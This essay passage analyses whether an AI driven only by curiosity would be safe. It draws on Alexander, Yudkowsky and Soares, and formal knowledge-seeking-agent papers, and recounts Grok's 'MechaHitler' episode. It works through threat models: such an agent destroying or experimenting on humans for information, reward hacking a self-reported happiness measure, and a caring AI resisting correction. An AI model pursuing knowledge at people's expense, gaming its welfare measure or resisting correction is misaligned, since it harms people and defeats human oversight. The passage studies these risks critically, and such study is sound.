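Alexander doubts that developers could make an AI driven only by curiosity. They can reward an AI whenever it acts curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it might one day destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would complicate what it is trying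 to understand.

A program can compute the reward from the agent's own learning, as the programs that played Atari games did, so developers needn't judge whether behaviour looks curious. This removes one source of error, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have learning as its goal, for the reasons Turner gave about reward in general.

Alexander grants that other companies have the same problem, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve. Developers can test obedience for years on ordinary office work, where a maximally curious AI wouldn't be much use. They also hope to have slightly superhuman AIs work on safety, and a curious one might prefer to study insects.

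xAI's chatbot Grok ran into trouble in 2025. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a hostile account of it. Grok had instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Changing its instructions didn't solve the problem, and he planned to train new versions on data without the contaminating material.

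Yudkowsky and Soares think this confirms that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. It is good evidence that xAI couldn't reliably control its chatbot, but we can learn little from it about curiosity. The chatbot had a written instruction to be frank, which isn't a drive to learn, and being too eager to please is hardly excessive truth-seeking. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that Musk had a real complaint, since companies that train their models never to offend anyone may also bias the models' answers.

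### A perfect knowledge-seeker

If developers overcame all this and built exactly the AI they wanted, it would be roughly like one that mathematicians have already described. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent that needs no teacher and has only one goal, to explore its world completely.

The agent begins with every computer program that might be generating its world, and gives each program $q$ a probability $\rho(q)$. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, only some programs, $Q_h$, are still consistent with what it has seen. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define its utility as

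$$u(h) = -\rho(h) = -\sum_{q \in Q_h} \rho(q)$$

The agent therefore wants to rule out as much as possible. If eight worlds are equally likely and pressing a switch would rule out four of them, pressing it would give a utility of −0.5. If opening a door would have a different result in each world, opening it would leave only one world and give a utility of −0.125, so the agent opens the door. Its utility depends only on what it will know a fixed number of steps from now, so it is willing to spend a long time building instruments first.

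Ring and Orseau ask what a knowledge-seeking agent would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own inputs. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to feed itself the maximum reward forever. An agent that wants its predictions to be right would feed itself something predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep using the box, because seeing inputs it programmed itself rules out no hypotheses about its environment. If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent becomes more timid, but survival alone still can't satisfy it.

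Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their case is mostly informal argument rather than proof. More importantly, they admire the agent for doing what its design implies, which is good only if the design is good.

The formula above assumes a world without chance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe two versions for worlds with chance. Let $w_\nu$ be the probability that the agent gives to world $\nu$, let $\nu(e)$ be the probability of observation $e$ in that world, and let $\xi(e)$ be the average of these probabilities, weighted by $w_\nu$. For a single observation, an entropy-seeking agent maximises $V_H$ and an information-seeking agent maximises $V_I$:

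$$V_H = -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e)$$

$$V_I = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The information-seeker values tossing the earlier coin, which might be fair or two-headed, only until it knows which it is. The entropy-seeker values the first toss at 0.81 bits and a toss of a coin it knows to be fair at 1 bit. It therefore values the coin most once it knows the coin is fair and has nothing left to learn from it, which is the noisy-TV problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two agents want the same thing if the world is deterministic.

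*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that the information-seeker doesn't treat noise as information. The agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. No real computer could run this agent exactly. Leike and Hutter show that a program with unlimited time could get as close as anyone likes to the agent's best behaviour, but there would be no way to tell when it was close enough.

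These definitions don't refer to anyone's welfare. People matter to the agent only as part of whatever produces its next observation, and the traps it avoids are only those that would trap the agent itself. If two experiments would teach it the same amount, it is indifferent between them, even if one kills every participant.

As a defender of Musk might point out, a curious agent would have some reason to spare humanity, because wiping it out would permanently destroy a source of knowledge. But sparing a city would also mean never learning what the agent could have learned by taking it apart, so the agent would compare how much it could learn from each option.

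### Would it find people interesting?

An AI driven only by curiosity might be interested in the wrong part of people. Alexander would like to believe that people are objectively more interesting than moon rocks because they are harder to predict. But if the most complicated thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. If human food culture turned out to be simple, it might feed everyone nutrient sludge. An AI that judged how interesting things are by their complexity might prefer random noise to people.

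Using information gain avoids the noise, but it still doesn't match what we mean by interesting. Learning the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards provides about 226 bits, if the agent has a hypothesis for each possible order and thinks them equally likely. Learning whether there was ever life on Mars provides at most 1 bit. The answer about Mars could be worth more if it settled other questions, but the agent could also find many more things like shuffled cards to learn about.

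Schmidhuber hoped that an AI searching for simple explanations would value humans, because we produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an objection that Yudkowsky raised with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009. The AI could build devices that produce complicated output from a short hidden seed and then reveal the seed. For example, a device might print a million apparently random binary digits and then reveal the 100-digit seed that generated them. An agent rewarded for compression progress would get almost a million bits of reward from it. The agent could build millions of these devices and wouldn't need any people.

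This works against compression progress, but a better formula can avoid it. An ideal information-seeker that already knew how the devices worked could gain at most 100 bits from each one, because the seed determines everything else. It is harder to answer Alexander's broader suspicion that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something very boring to us probably satisfies the definition better than anything we value.

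A designer could instead tell the AI to be curious about whatever people find interesting. That would rule out fingers, seeds and packs of cards. But people are also fascinated by wars and murders, and describing human taste may be about as hard as describing human morality, a task Musk hoped to avoid.

### Would the interest last?

Even an AI that began by studying happy people might move on to other experiments, including harmful ones. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they returned to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

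The best reply is that the AI could not finish learning about people. A free society keeps inventing music, sciences and disputes, so observing it might reward a curious AI indefinitely. An AI that wanted this to continue would have a reason to leave people free.

But the AI would also weigh people against other uses of the same resources. If it could learn 100 units a year forever from human civilisation, and 500 from a giant particle accelerator built from the same materials, it would build the accelerator. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of people, intelligent lizards might sound more interesting to it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI that cared about truth above all else, arguing that happy, healthy, free humans aren't an especially efficient way to pursue or produce truths.

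Schmidhuber's remark about sunlight suggests an answer to this. If space offers a billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives, the AI gives up only about a billionth of its potential energy supply by leaving the Earth alone. That would be worthwhile if the AI valued what it could learn from humans at least as much as that energy, even if humans were an inefficient source of knowledge.

This is a decent argument that a curious AI might let humanity survive, but it has two gaps. The AI would start on Earth, and nearby resources could be worth far more to it than a billionth of the total if they let it expand sooner. It could also keep people alive but unhappy, since abundant sunlight wouldn't make happy people more informative than miserable ones.

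### From interest to welfare

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but as Alexander observes, this is usually bad for the flies. Musk's example of chimpanzees is also somewhat weak. Many people who protect chimpanzees care about them as well as finding them interesting, and chimpanzees are still endangered, partly because other people clear forests for unrelated reasons.

Alexander thinks a curious AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then switch to simulations. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, it could use crude ones, like the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

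Curiosity could give the AI a reason to leave some people alone. A simulation can show only what follows from the model behind it, so a careful knowledge-seeker would want to check its results against real people. It would also want to observe people living freely, because people in tanks behave differently, just as a zoologist goes to the forest to learn how chimpanzees live.

A curious AI wouldn't necessarily need to watch very many people. If it wanted to know what share of people would make a certain choice, watching 10,000 randomly chosen people would give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Watching 8 billion would reduce this to about 0.0006 points. Studying some questions, such as how a world economy behaves, would take far more than 10,000 people, but few would require everyone.

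The argument is weakest on welfare. Alexander suggests that the AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Under the information-seeker's formula, this can be the best choice. After watching a prosperous society for a century, the agent could predict most of what another prosperous year would bring, and would expect to learn more from a famine. The better it understood a good state of affairs, the more reason it would have to change it. An AI that wanted to know how people live without interference would not cause a famine, but it also wouldn't send food if one began on its own.

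### Adding care for people

Alexander thinks that understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the only one. Suppose a designer adds care for people by setting the AI's reward to knowledge plus 0.1 times welfare. If a famine would add 50 units of knowledge and reduce welfare by 1,000 units, allowing it scores −50, so the AI prevents it. But if the famine would add 200 units of knowledge, allowing it scores +100, so the AI lets it happen. A firm limit, such as never learning anything by making people worse off, would rule out allowing the famine in either case.

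If the AI also cares about people, its curiosity becomes useful in a new way, because it has to find out what is good for them before it can provide it. The theory of knowledge-seeking agents includes a similar combination. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that pursues both information and reward. When it expects to learn more than a certain threshold, it follows the best information-seeking plan for a while. Otherwise, it takes one step towards reward and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero, but slowly enough that exploration takes up a share of the agent's time that also shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the agent's average performance approaches the best possible.

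If the reward measured human welfare, BayesExp would spend nearly all its time helping people, but it would ignore their welfare completely while exploring. Its performance guarantee wouldn't protect them either, because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that killed everyone in an early experiment would meet this standard perfectly, since nothing it did afterwards could improve anybody's life. To be safe, the AI's concern for people would have to limit how it explores, as well as what it does with the results.

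Somebody also has to define welfare and decide how much it counts, which again raises Musk's question about whose morality to use. A poor definition encourages reward hacking. For example, if the AI measured welfare by asking people how happy they were, it could score well by teaching them to say they were happy. Developers who can't reliably make an AI curious can't reliably make it caring either, so a second value gives them two things to get right. Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI to behave well while it is weak does little to determine what it will pursue once it is superintelligent, so they expect developers to fail at both.

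In 2023, Alexander preferred to work first on AI systems that follow orders, and to choose a final goal later. He could imagine eventually asking an AI to be moral in the sense found in human literature, but thought that anyone who started there would get it wrong. Obedience is dangerous if the wrong person gives the orders, but it lets people correct mistakes. An AI that cared about us but wasn't obedient might resist correction for our own sake if it had a mistaken idea of what is good for us.
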